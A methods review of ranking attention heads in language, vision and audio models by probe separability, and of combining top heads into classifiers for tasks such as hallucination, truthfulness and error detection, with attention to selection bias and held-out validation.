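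Claims about where the best heads are located are sometimes weaker than they sound. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) scored the heads of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, on detecting whether an answer fits the context supplied with it. The paper places the best heads in the middle and deeper layers because 16 of the top 20 are in layers 10 to 31. But those layers make up 22 of the model's 32, so a random choice of 20 heads would put about 14 there.

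Most recent papers also report that only a few heads score highly. In *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) sorted the steps of visual reasoning problems into eight functions, such as arithmetic or recognising objects, and trained a probe on each head to detect each function. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads exceeded 90% accuracy on any function, and for most functions the share was under 1%.

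How sparse a map looks depends on the cut-off, however. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, ran a similar study on text-only models. They trained one non-linear classifier on all heads together and scored each head by its contribution to the classifier's decision. Their scores therefore don't measure each head's separability, but their head counts also depend on the cut-off. In Llama 3.1 8B, inference had the smallest share of heads above a fixed threshold, 3.4%, or about 35 heads. When they instead placed the cut-off at the bend in the curve of ranked scores, inference had 139 heads and arithmetic only 59.

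The type of probe also affects the scores. In Gemma-3, more heads scored high for sycophancy with a non-linear probe than with a linear one. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that answer correctness can be read from many heads, but that few of them affect the answer.

Evidence on overlap between tasks is mixed. In Gemma-3-4B, the top 32 heads for sycophancy and the top 32 for truthfulness share about a third of their members. The model has 272 heads, so two unrelated lists of 32 would share only about 12%. Jiang and colleagues find mostly low correlations between the maps for their eight functions. Different labels may explain why this seems to contradict the link between syntax and semantics in BERT. Jo and Myaeng's probes predict a property of the sentence, and every task can use the same sentence. Jiang and colleagues' probes separate one function from the other seven, so the positive examples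 for arithmetic are negative examples for every other function. A head can be good at detecting arithmetic without being good at separating, say, recall from inference.

The pattern of scores across heads seems to stay similar after further training but to differ between model families. Choi and colleagues compared Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with models that other developers had made by adding vision to them. Scores in the original models and their descendants had correlations of 0.77 to 0.98 when the probing data were comparable. Vicuna and its descendants still had correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 when the datasets differed. The correlation between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B was at most 0.08, which is unsurprising because head numbers are arbitrary.

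Choi and colleagues recorded activations after the output projection, so their scores do not measure individual heads. But the stability they found probably extends to individual heads, because the attention weights barely changed between Vicuna and its descendants. The average difference was 0.03, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, report fairly high correlations between models' score maps, even across model families. Their probes receive each head's output together with the average over all heads in its layer. If that average already reveals the function, every head in the layer gets a good score. Two models could then have similar maps because their scores change similarly from layer to layer, whatever the individual heads do.

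### Ranking heads by the words they promote

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) also ranks heads, but without labels or a probe. It uses the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary. Each row of this matrix is the direction that raises the score of one word piece. To find heads for a concept such as countries, the method keeps only the rows for country names and measures how well those rows can reconstruct what each head adds to the residual stream.

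The reconstruction works greedily. The algorithm picks the row that best matches the head's updates over all the texts, fits the updates with it, subtracts the fit, and looks for the row that best matches the remainder. It usually repeats this 50 times. If $H$ holds the head's updates, one text per row, $D_S$ holds the chosen directions and $W$ the fitted coefficients, the score is the share of variance explained:

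$$\text{score} = 1-\frac{\lVert H-WD_S\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H\rVert_F^2}.$$

When the same algorithm can choose from the whole vocabulary, it gives a short description of each head. For one head in layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the first five directions the algorithm chose were those for "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". For another head, they were all directions for names of months.

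Basile and colleagues tested the country ranking by reversing the sign of the top heads' outputs while Mistral answered trivia questions. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the model's heads, clearly hurt performance on questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell more gradually, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

A head can rank high on this score and low on separability, or the reverse. A head that promotes country names would do so for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", so it might score highly for countries even though its output doesn't indicate which statement is true. For an example of the reverse, suppose a head's output varies with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 directions. In one further direction, the standard deviation within each class is only 0.1, but the class means are 0.4 apart. The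 classes are then four standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.998, yet that direction accounts for about 0.05% of the head's variance. A linear probe would easily separate the classes, but the direction would add very little to a score based on explained variance, even if it matched a word exactly.

The unembedding matrix is also less suited to measuring early heads. Their outputs may matter only through what later layers compute from them, and need not align with the unembedding direction of any word. Separability isn't biased towards later heads in this way.

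### What else can make scores uneven

The label may simply have been in the residual stream already. Suppose it adds a fixed vector $u$ to some set $T$ of the tokens a head can see, so that $x_j=r_j+yu$ for those tokens, with $y=\pm1$, and $x_j=r_j$ for the rest. If the attention weights don't depend on the label, the head's output is

$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}W_V r_j \;+\; y\Big(\sum_{j\in T}a_{ij}\Big)W_V u.$$

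The second term makes the label readable even though the head has computed nothing about it. Two heads in the same layer will still get different scores if one attends more to the tokens in $T$, or if its value matrix preserves more of $u$. When every token carries the label, the attention weights in the brackets add up to one, so only the value matrix matters.

A trend in head scores across layers may just follow the trend in the residual stream, where probes can also be very accurate. In Gemma-3, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 detects sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy. *DePass* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes on the residual stream of Llama and Qwen models become more accurate with depth, often exceeding 90% in the middle and later layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds a peak in the middle layers instead. Probing the residual stream at the same token, just before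 the layer runs, gives a baseline for a head's score. If the head does clearly better, it has probably brought in information from other tokens.

Task difficulty also affects how scores vary across heads. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, nearly every head in every layer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with close to 100% accuracy. With 300 test examples, one extra mistake lowers a head's accuracy by a third of a percentage point, so the ranking among such heads is largely arbitrary. On a very hard task, most heads score near chance, and their order is due to noise.

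Very easy tasks should also raise the suspicion that probes are relying on surface cues. Hu and colleagues took their harmful prompts from two safety datasets and their harmless ones from Natural Questions, a collection of ordinary questions, so a probe could succeed by recognising the style of each source. They interpret the accuracy in early layers as a sign that the model already distinguishes harmful from safe prompts there, but their data can't rule out that the probes are detecting style.

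Other work on harmfulness suggests that probes can be less accurate on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on a separate set of prompts, and the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes on the attention output of whole layers in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 90% accuracy on data like their training data and 65% on data from other sources.

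Length is an especially easy cue to overlook, and 12 heads of BERT-base can sort sentences into six length classes with 95% accuracy. In Choi and colleagues' example, the correct answer is "Isla Fisher" and the false one is a full sentence about a hill in the Lake District. If false answers are usually longer, heads that track length will rank highly for truthfulness. The sycophancy data has a similar weakness. In the paper's sample pair, the sycophantic reply contains an apology and the other doesn't. Training the same probes to predict length, or matching the classes for length and wording, would show how much a map depends on such cues.

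Scores measured at a single token can show no pattern across layers even when the information is present. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict a reasoning model's final answer from its internal vectors partway through its reasoning. Linear probes on a single token stayed near chance at every layer and position, but probes that could weight and combine many tokens succeeded in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's. Attention heads may be less sensitive to the choice of token than other parts of a model. On a synthetic reasoning task, *ChainSearch* (2026) found that the directions linear probes learn for correctness changed less from token to token at attention heads than at other components.

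Later layers may hold information in a form that suits linear probes less well. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) compares two estimates of how many dimensions the head outputs of image models occupy. One assumes that the outputs lie on a flat surface, and the other allows a curved one. In OpenCLIP-L, the flat estimate was 1.5 times the curved one in the first layer and 3.2 times in the last, so the outputs lay on increasingly curved surfaces. A flat boundary can still separate two classes on a curved surface, and the result comes from images, not text. But if linear scores fall towards the end of a model, a small non-linear probe can help show whether the information has disappeared or is still there in a non-linear form.

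## Using the top-ranked heads as features for a classifier

Building a classifier from a ranking requires choosing how many heads to keep and how to combine them. One option is to concatenate the outputs of the chosen heads and train a single classifier on the resulting vector, as Jo and Myaeng did with BERT. Another is to classify the example separately from each head's output and take a vote, with equal or different weights.

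### Joining and voting

Joining the heads' outputs gives the classifier the most information, but also the most parameters to learn. The outputs of 32 heads of Llama 3.1 8B contain 4,096 numbers, so even a linear classifier needs 4,096 weights. Gulati and Wunder join 32 heads and warn that the fit may be unstable because, although they had thousands of labelled answers, few of them were wrong. Ma and colleagues shrink each head's output to 64 numbers with a shared linear map and then join all the heads, which gives 65,536 inputs for Llama 3.1 8B.

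Voting suits small datasets because each head's classifier takes only 128 numbers as input and an unweighted vote adds no parameters to fit. How much voting improves accuracy depends on how often the heads are wrong together. Suppose 20 heads are each right 70% of the time on a two-class task. The majority would be right 97% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 70% of the time if they all made the same mistakes.

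### Sparse attention vectors

Mitra and colleagues developed the best-known voting method. Their paper first circulated around the end of November 2024 as *Sparse Attention Vectors* and appeared under its present title at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in 2025. The method ranks heads by the accuracy of the nearest-class-mean rule described above, using their outputs at the last token and about 20 labelled examples per class, and keeps the best 20. For a new example, each of these heads votes for the class whose mean is most similar to its output, and the class with the most votes wins. For a two-class task and heads with 128 outputs, the classifier consists of 40 class means, or 5,120 numbers.

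Mitra and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model that takes images and text. They compared the method with the model's own zero-shot answers and with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training small matrices added to its weights.

| Task | Zero-shot | LoRA | 20 heads voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination detection | 34.7 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 45.0 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

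The 46-point gain over zero-shot on hallucination detection is large partly because the model's own answers were a very weak baseline. The question has two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. LoRA achieved most of the same gain. On BLINK, the heads gained 6.8 points over zero-shot, while LoRA gained only 2.0.

Individual heads also worked better than whole layers. On NaturalBench, which uses pairs of similar images to stop models from succeeding on language alone, the method scored 35.1 with heads and 28.4 with layers. This is probably because a layer's output sums all its heads, so the uninformative ones add noise to every comparison.

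Heads chosen for one task did not work well on a different kind of task. Mitra and colleagues chose heads using VLGuard, a dataset about unsafe images and requests, and then used them to detect hallucinations. These heads scored 55.3, compared with 80.8 for heads chosen on hallucination detection itself.

The method inflates every head's accuracy by scoring the head on the same examples used to compute its class means. The scores are also coarse. With 40 examples, accuracy can take only 41 values, so in a model with hundreds of heads, many must tie. If dozens are tied at 100%, the scores do not determine which 20 to keep.

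### A finer score for choosing heads

De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection*, found such ties when they had only four examples per class. Many heads classified all the examples correctly. Their remedy was to replace accuracy with the average probability that a head gives to the correct class:

$$s_h=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p^h_{y_i}(x_i).$$

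To get the probabilities, they model each head's outputs as Gaussian clusters, one per class, with a shared covariance estimated with shrinkage. Two heads that classify every example correctly can now get different scores if one separates the classes by a wider margin. The scores are still computed on the same examples used to fit the clusters, so using probabilities breaks ties but doesn't remove the inflation.

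They then average the probabilities from the 20 best heads. On 12 image datasets, with Qwen2-VL-7B and four examples per class, this gave an average accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 80.0% for sparse attention vectors and 79.9% for a linear probe on the model's final vector. The gain over sparse attention vectors was larger on a version of NaturalBench where the task is to judge whether a caption matches an image. With 20 examples per class, the share of groups with all four image-caption pairs classified correctly rose from 42.5% to 51.9%.

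The way the heads were combined contributed little to these gains. On tasks with ten classes and four examples each, De Senneville and colleagues compared eight rules, from a majority vote to weights learned from the examples. The majority vote scored 93.85% and the best learned weights 94.04%, each with an uncertainty of about 0.4 points. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the classifier inside each head and the choice of heads.

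Their experiments also suggest that a ranking can carry over between similar tasks. Twenty heads chosen on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, scored an average of 93.8% across ten other image datasets, compared with 94.1% for heads chosen separately for each task. A ranking may carry over less well between detecting unsafe requests and detecting hallucinated statements, which have less in common than recognising flowers and aircraft.

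### Letting each class weight the heads differently

A head that recognises dog barks well may be useless for telling two engines apart, but a plain vote gives it equal weight in both cases. In *CALM*, Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead give each head a separate weight for every class. They work mainly with models that take sound as input.

Each head first turns its cosine similarities into class probabilities $p_c^h(x)$ with a softmax. For a training example of class $c$, the head's margin is the amount by which the correct class beats its closest rival:

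$$m_c^h(x)=\max\Big(0,\;p_c^h(x)-\max_{c'\ne c}p_{c'}^h(x)\Big).$$

A head that gives 0.7 to the correct class and 0.2 to the next has a margin of 0.5. If it prefers a wrong class, its margin is zero. The average margin over the training examples of class $c$ is the head's reliability for that class, $r_c^h$. CALM keeps the $k$ most reliable heads for each class, a set written $\mathcal H_c$, and combines them as follows:

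$$w_c^h=\frac{\exp(r_c^h/\tau)}{\sum_{g\in\mathcal H_c}\exp(r_c^g/\tau)},\qquad \text{score}_c(x)=\sum_{h\in\mathcal H_c}w_c^h\,p_c^h(x).$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Mehta and colleagues set $\tau=0.5$. Since reliability lies between 0 and 1, one selected head can then count at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much as another for the same class. Choosing which heads to keep for each class can therefore matter as much as the weights.

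| Benchmark | Model | Equal votes | CALM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 (everyday sounds) | Qwen2-Audio | 99.00 | 99.00 | 0.00 |
| ESC-50 | Qwen2.5-Omni | 99.00 | 99.25 | +0.25 |
| VGGSound (309 kinds of sound) | Qwen2-Audio | 85.64 | 88.15 | +2.51 |
| VGGSound | Qwen2.5-Omni | 87.11 | 87.85 | +0.74 |
| VGGSound with video | Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.49 | 91.02 | +1.53 |
| AudioSet (527 overlapping classes) | Qwen2-Audio | 44.88 | 59.40 | +14.52 |
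| AudioSet | Qwen2.5-Omni | 69.52 | 70.50 | +0.98 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.72 | 72.80 | +4.08 |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.27 | 99.23 | +0.96 |
| LA-Spoof (real or synthetic speech) | Qwen2-Audio | 72.00 | 61.10 | −10.90 |
| LA-Spoof | Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.64 | 81.99 | +8.35 |

*Accuracy in per cent, except for LA-Spoof, where the score is macro-F1, which counts both classes equally.*

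Most of the gains are below three points. The largest is on AudioSet with Qwen2-Audio, and it shrinks to about one point with the other model. Its baseline, equal votes, is also weak, scoring below the model's own answers (46.59). ESC-50 left almost no room for improvement.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the loss on LA-Spoof to overfitting, since the task has only two classes and few examples from which to learn separate weights for each class. Giving each head one weight for both classes raised Qwen2-Audio's score from 61.10 to 69.07, still below its score when all heads had equal votes.

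The definition of reliability may be another cause. It averages the margin only over examples of class $c$, so a head that classifies every recording as synthetic by a large margin would have high reliability for the synthetic class. With a single weight per head, its errors on real speech would lower that weight. A head is less likely to be this biased towards one class when there are 309 classes, which is consistent with separate weights doing better on VGGSound.

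A linear probe can beat voting even when there are few labels. It scored 85.13 on LA-Spoof with Qwen2-Audio, well above both voting methods, although it did worse than both on VGGSound.

### How many heads to keep

Mehta and colleagues varied the number of heads on VGGSound with Qwen2-Audio, repeating each test on ten random sets of training examples.

| Heads kept | Equal votes | CALM (heads per class) |
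|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.22 | 86.38 |
| 40 | 85.20 | 87.46 |
| 100 | 85.37 | 88.22 |
| 300 | 85.65 | 88.45 |

With equal votes, using 280 more heads adds less than half a point. CALM gains more from additional heads, probably because each class can draw on different ones. On Qwen2.5-Omni, its score rose from 78.1% with five heads to 87.9% with 40, then fell slightly to 87.0% with 100. De Senneville and colleagues tested up to 50 heads and found a similar pattern, with a steep rise over the first ten and no loss afterwards.

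A simple model explains why the curve flattens. Suppose each head's probe gives a score with a within-class variance of 1, the class means are $\delta$ apart, and the scores of any two heads have a within-class correlation of $\rho$. Averaging $k$ heads leaves the gap between the means unchanged but reduces the noise, so the classes are now

$$\delta_k=\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

standard deviations apart. With $\rho=0.5$, ten heads improve the separation by a factor of 1.35 and 20 heads by 1.38, while infinitely many would reach only 1.41. With no correlation, 20 heads would improve it by 4.5. The correlation between heads thus limits the benefit of adding more, even if every new head is as good as the first.

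A classifier trained on the joined outputs of several heads can improve as more heads are included. Gulati and Wunder's logistic regression kept improving up to 128 heads, although their small neural network did not. The detector of unsupported answers in *AggTruth* (2025) worked best with at least about half of a model's heads, though 10% to 20% were enough for some tasks. Its features are a small set of numbers per head that summarize attention weights, so each extra head adds far fewer parameters than it would if the features were head outputs.

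The number of heads should therefore be chosen on validation data, and random or low-ranked heads make a useful comparison. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) applied head selection to models that control robots. Even the worst 20 of 144 heads reached 81.25% accuracy on a two-class test, and the paper concludes that most heads carry some of the relevant information. The overlap between the heads selected for different tasks ranged from 5% to 74%. The paper takes the low overlaps as evidence of task-specific heads, but if nearly all heads do well, small differences in the data could also change which ones rank highest.

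Mehta and colleagues found a much larger difference on VGGSound, where five random heads scored 27.4% and the five that CALM chose for each class scored 78.1%. The random heads also had random weights, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the ranking alone.

### Why the best heads may not make the best set

A classifier combines heads that the ranking scored one at a time. For example, four heads, P, Q, R and S, might each give a single probe score with a within-class variance of 1. The gap between the class means is 2.0 for P, 1.9 for Q, 1.0 for R and zero for S. Their AUROCs are 0.921, 0.910, 0.760 and 0.500, so P and Q rank highest.

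Now suppose that P's noise has a correlation of 0.9 with Q's, none with R's, and 0.9 with S's. If two heads have gaps $a$ and $b$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the best linear combination separates the classes by

$$\delta^2=\frac{a^2-2\rho ab+b^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

For P and Q this gives $\delta=2.01$, barely more than the 2.0 of P alone. For P and R it gives 2.24.

| Heads used | AUROC, equal average | AUROC, best linear weights |
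|---|---|---|
| P alone | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| P and Q (the top two) | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| P and R | 0.933 | 0.943 |
| P and S | 0.766 | 0.999 |

Q mostly duplicates P, including its mistakes. R is much weaker but makes different mistakes, so adding it to P helps more than adding Q. S can't separate the classes at all on its own, but it improves P the most, because subtracting 0.9 times S's score from P's removes most of the noise. No ranking by individual separability would select S, and averaging its score with P's gives a worse result than P alone. Only a classifier trained on the joined outputs can find the right weights, and it needs enough labels to estimate the correlation.

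### Choosing heads as a set

Greedy forward selection starts with the best single head. It then tries each remaining head alongside the ones already chosen, keeps the one that improves validation performance most, and repeats until no head improves it. In the example it would choose P and then S. Choosing 20 of 1,024 heads this way means training about 20,000 small classifiers. With so many comparisons, the method will select some heads by chance. It can also miss two heads that help only as a pair, since neither would be added first.

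*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a version for whole layers that takes less compute. It goes down the list of top-ranked layers and adds each one only if it improves performance. Applied to heads, this method would skip many duplicates, but it would never test a head like S if the list left out the lowest-ranked heads.

A sparse penalty considers all the heads at once. It trains one logistic regression on all the joined outputs and charges for every head in use:

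$$\min_{b,\,w}\;\sum_i\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y_i\left(b+\sum_h w_h\cdot z_i^h\right)}\Big)+\lambda\sum_h\lVert w_h\rVert .$$

Here $w_h$ holds all the weights on head $h$. This penalty, called the group lasso, uses the length of $w_h$ rather than its square, so it can set all of a head's weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads. The group lasso can keep a pair like P and S, but among near-duplicates a small change in the data may change which one it keeps. The selected heads are therefore a usable set of features, but a poor guide to where the information is.

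A diversity term keeps the original ranking but lowers a head's score if it resembles the heads already chosen. One measure of resemblance is centred kernel alignment, which *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) uses to measure redundancy between heads. If $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ hold the centred outputs of two heads, one example per row, its linear form is

$$\text{CKA}(a,b)=\frac{\lVert Z_a^\top Z_b\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z_a^\top Z_a\rVert_F\,\lVert Z_b^\top Z_b\rVert_F}.$$

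The alignment between two heads is zero if their outputs are uncorrelated and one if the outputs match up to rotation and scale. The next head to add is the one with the highest separability score after subtracting a constant times its greatest alignment with any head already in the set.

However, similar heads are not always redundant. In the example, Q and S both have a correlation of 0.9 with P, but Q adds almost nothing and S adds a lot. A penalty on correlation would penalise them equally. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) found a related problem when training models with a penalty meant to reduce redundancy. The penalty was largest for the heads that interacted most strongly, so it pushed apart heads with complementary roles, such as tracking the subject and tracking the object, and performance fell on tasks that needed both.

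Twenty examples per class are too few to estimate how a thousand heads vary together, so an equal vote among the top 20 is a sensible default. With thousands of labels, the group lasso or greedy selection is worth trying, and a diversity term is most useful for quickly shortening the list of candidates beforehand.

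## Checking the ranking on held-out data

The top-ranked head is there partly because its output separates the classes and partly because the test examples happened to suit it, so its score usually falls on new examples. Chance also affects the order of the heads. Heads that do well on new examples from one dataset may still fail on another dataset.

### How far luck can lift the best head

Suppose none of a model's 1,024 heads carries any information about a label, and a researcher tests one probe per head on 200 balanced examples. Every probe is guessing, so its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/200}$, or 3.5 percentage points. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the heads' errors are independent, the best head should therefore reach about

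$$50\%+3.25\times3.5\%\approx61\%$$

by luck alone. The best 32 heads would average about 58%. On new examples, they would all fall back to 50%.

This selection bias arises even if the researcher trained the probes on other data, because the researcher uses the same 200 examples to choose the best head and to score it. With 2,000 test examples, the best head's expected score would be 53.6%. The standard error of AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. One of Gulati and Wunder's test sets has 1,319 answers, of which only 80 are wrong. On such a set, the AUROC of an uninformative head has a standard error of 0.033, so the best of 1,024 would reach about 0.61.

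Real heads tend to make mistakes on the same examples, which reduces the bias. If the errors of every pair of heads had a correlation of 0.5, the best head in the first example would reach about 58% instead of 61%.

Selection also inflates the scores of heads that do carry information. Suppose the heads' true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing on 200 examples adds noise of 3.46 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of 4.6 points and the best one is about 75%. The share of their variance that reflects real differences between heads is

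$$r=\frac{3^2}{3^2+3.46^2}=0.43.$$

On average, only this share of the best head's 15-point lead survives on new examples, where its accuracy would be about 66%.

### Separate data for fitting, choosing and reporting

A researcher should use different examples to train the probes, choose the heads and report the result. With 2,000 labelled texts, they might train on 1,000, choose heads on 500 and report results on the last 500. They also have to choose the number of heads, the amount of shrinkage and the token position before looking at the last 500.

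Training and choosing can share data if labels are short. Gulati and Wunder do both on the training set, which inflates the scores they rank by but not the results they report on the test set. When even a single test set would use up too many labels, nested cross-validation lets every example serve in turn:

1. Divide the examples into five parts and set one aside.
2. Score every head by ordinary cross-validation on the other four parts, then choose the heads and all other settings.
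3. Train the final classifier on those four parts and test it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five results.

With 1,024 heads and five inner folds, this requires training 25,600 small probes, but the language model processes each text only once. Each round may choose different heads, so the average describes the whole procedure rather than any single list of heads.

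Ordinary cross-validation doesn't remove selection bias. Choi and colleagues score each head by its average validation accuracy over five folds, which is a fair estimate for a head picked in advance. But the highest average overestimates the chosen head's accuracy, because the same examples were used to choose it. To avoid reporting this inflated figure as a result, they score heads on 292 examples from a hallucination benchmark and test their method on the other 9,708.

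Random splits can also leak information when examples are related. Li and colleagues' truthfulness data has about seven question-and-answer pairs per question. If a random split puts answers to the same question on both sides, a probe can score higher by recognising the question. All pairs from one question should go into the same part of the split.

Related examples also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Gulati and Wunder tested their probes on school mathematics problems with new names and numbers. The AUROC changed by between −0.023 and +0.029, but the confidence intervals extended about 0.1 either way because all the problems came from 100 templates. Generating more problems from the same templates wouldn't have narrowed the intervals much.

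Duplicates across a data split are easy to miss. Gulati and Wunder copied wrong answers to balance the classes, then held out part of the training data to decide when to stop training their neural network. Copies of the same answer could therefore end up in both the held-out part and the part used for training. Their test set was unaffected.

### Three questions about a ranking

| Question | Test | What a failure suggests |
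|---|---|---|
| Do the chosen heads still score well? | A fresh test set, and a run with shuffled labels | The scores came from luck or leaked data |
| Do the heads stay in the same order? | Rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap between samples | The order depends on which examples the researcher drew |
| Do the chosen heads work elsewhere? | A different dataset | The heads pick up something specific to the first dataset |

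These tests can give different results. If 200 heads are equally good, any 32 of them will do well on fresh data, but two samples will produce very different lists. Either list can be used to build a classifier, but it is almost useless for deciding which heads are special.

### Do the scores hold up?

A shuffled-label run repeats the entire procedure after randomly reassigning the labels, so that there is nothing to find. Let $M$ be the best head's score with the real labels and $M_b$ the best head's score in shuffle $b$. After $B$ shuffles, the chance of doing this well by luck is roughly

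$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: M_b\ge M\}}{1+B}.$$

The heads keep their real correlations in every shuffle, so the calculation doesn't require them to be independent. Repeating the choice of heads each time is important because shuffling labels only for the winning head would compare the best of 1,024 heads with a typical one.

The same shuffles can expose leakage, because a shuffled run should average chance accuracy on examples that played no part in training or selection. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies models trained on small formal tasks, used ten shuffles across three model seeds. On a two-class task, its control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes were almost perfect.

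In their main experiment, Gulati and Wunder built probes for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B using the training answers to GSM8K and to MATH, a set of competition-level problems. They then tested the probes on new answers. Each probe averaged the predictions of five small neural networks trained on the top 32 heads. They fixed this configuration in advance for all six combinations of model and dataset.

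Their baseline was the model's own judgment of each solution, measured as the probability it gave to "yes" relative to "no". This ranks answers much more finely than a bare "yes" or "no". They then used each of the two scores to pick out the 5% of test answers most likely to be wrong.

| Model and dataset | Wrong answers | AUROC, verdict | AUROC, probe | Errors caught, verdict | Errors caught, probe | Most possible |
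|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8% | 40.2% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

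*Errors caught are for a reviewer who checks 5% of the answers. The last column is what a perfect score would catch.*

The probe's AUROC was higher in five of the six cases, by 0.030 to 0.169. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K it was 0.015 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to +0.017, so the data don't show a difference. At the 5% budget, the probe caught more errors in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

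The gains on MATH are small partly because checking 5% of the answers can catch at most about a tenth of the errors when half of all answers are wrong. Almost every Llama answer that the probe flagged on MATH was wrong, so the probe could hardly have caught more.

The probe still has one advantage in this comparison, because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the verdict needs no labels. To make the comparison fairer, Gulati and Wunder suggest training the same kind of classifier on the verdict, surface statistics and other measures that don't require access to the model's internals.

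Gulati and Wunder's results also don't show how much the ranking contributed, because we can't tell from a sweep down the ranked list whether 32 random heads would have done as well. They ran the sweep, from 8 to 128 heads, on the test set, so they rightly decline to choose a better configuration from it.

*HalluTracer* averages the predictions of one attention head from every layer. In nine combinations of model and dataset, picking each layer's head at random came within 0.7 AUROC points of picking the best one. Averaging over dozens of layers probably makes up for weaker individual heads, so the choice of heads may matter more for a classifier that uses only a few.

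### Does the order hold up?

The cleanest test of stability is to divide the labelled examples into two halves, rank the heads separately on each and compare the lists. Spearman's rank correlation compares the full order, and top-$k$ overlap counts the heads that appear among the best $k$ in both. Some papers instead report the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which gives lower numbers. Two lists of 32 that share 16 heads have an overlap of 50% but a Jaccard index of 0.33. Two random lists of 32 from 1,024 heads would share one head on average.

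The share $r$ from the earlier example is also the expected correlation between scores from two independent tests. If $r=0.43$ and the true accuracies follow a normal distribution, the top-32 lists from the two tests would have only about five heads in common. Testing on 2,000 examples instead of 200 would raise $r$ to 0.88 and the overlap to about 18 heads. Identifying the best heads can therefore take far more labels than finding some heads that work.

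A high correlation over the whole model can also be misleading. If early layers score near chance and later layers score well, two rankings will correlate strongly even if the order within each layer is random. Reporting the correlation within each layer avoids this.

*HalluTracer* provides some evidence on stability, though for layers rather than heads. One comparison in the paper represents each layer by its best head or heads, then uses the training data to select a single layer in each of five cross-validation folds. The selected layer was the same in all five folds for only 4 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and for Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark it was different in every fold. Any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their examples, so the selection would probably vary even more across independent samples.

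Gulati and Wunder refitted one version of their probe on resampled training data, reselecting the heads each time, which measures how much the final AUROC varies. They don't report how many of the 32 heads stayed the same across refits, so their results support using the list as a set of features but not treating it as a fixed group.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, ranked attention heads to detect which words of a supplied passage a model uses in its answer. Their features are attention ratios rather than head outputs. The ratio is the share of a head's attention to the passage that falls on a given token, so each head contributes one number per token. They trained one logistic regression on all the heads together and ranked the heads by the size of their coefficients. They repeated the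 selection of heads with 100 random seeds.

About 5% of heads had large coefficients, and Huang and colleagues report that the same heads consistently ranked highest across seeds. They don't give an overlap figure or explain what the seeds changed. If the seeds changed only the starting weights, agreement was almost guaranteed, because regularised logistic regression has a single best solution. Agreement is much stronger evidence for the ranking if the seeds changed the training examples.

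Other stability tests need to be interpreted with similar care. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) ranks the heads in one layer by an attention-based score, using only part of the data. It finds that the top eight heads come to match the reference set as the sample grows. If the reference set comes from the full data, the two sets must match once the sample includes all of it. Two random sets of eight heads from a layer of 32 would also share two heads on average.

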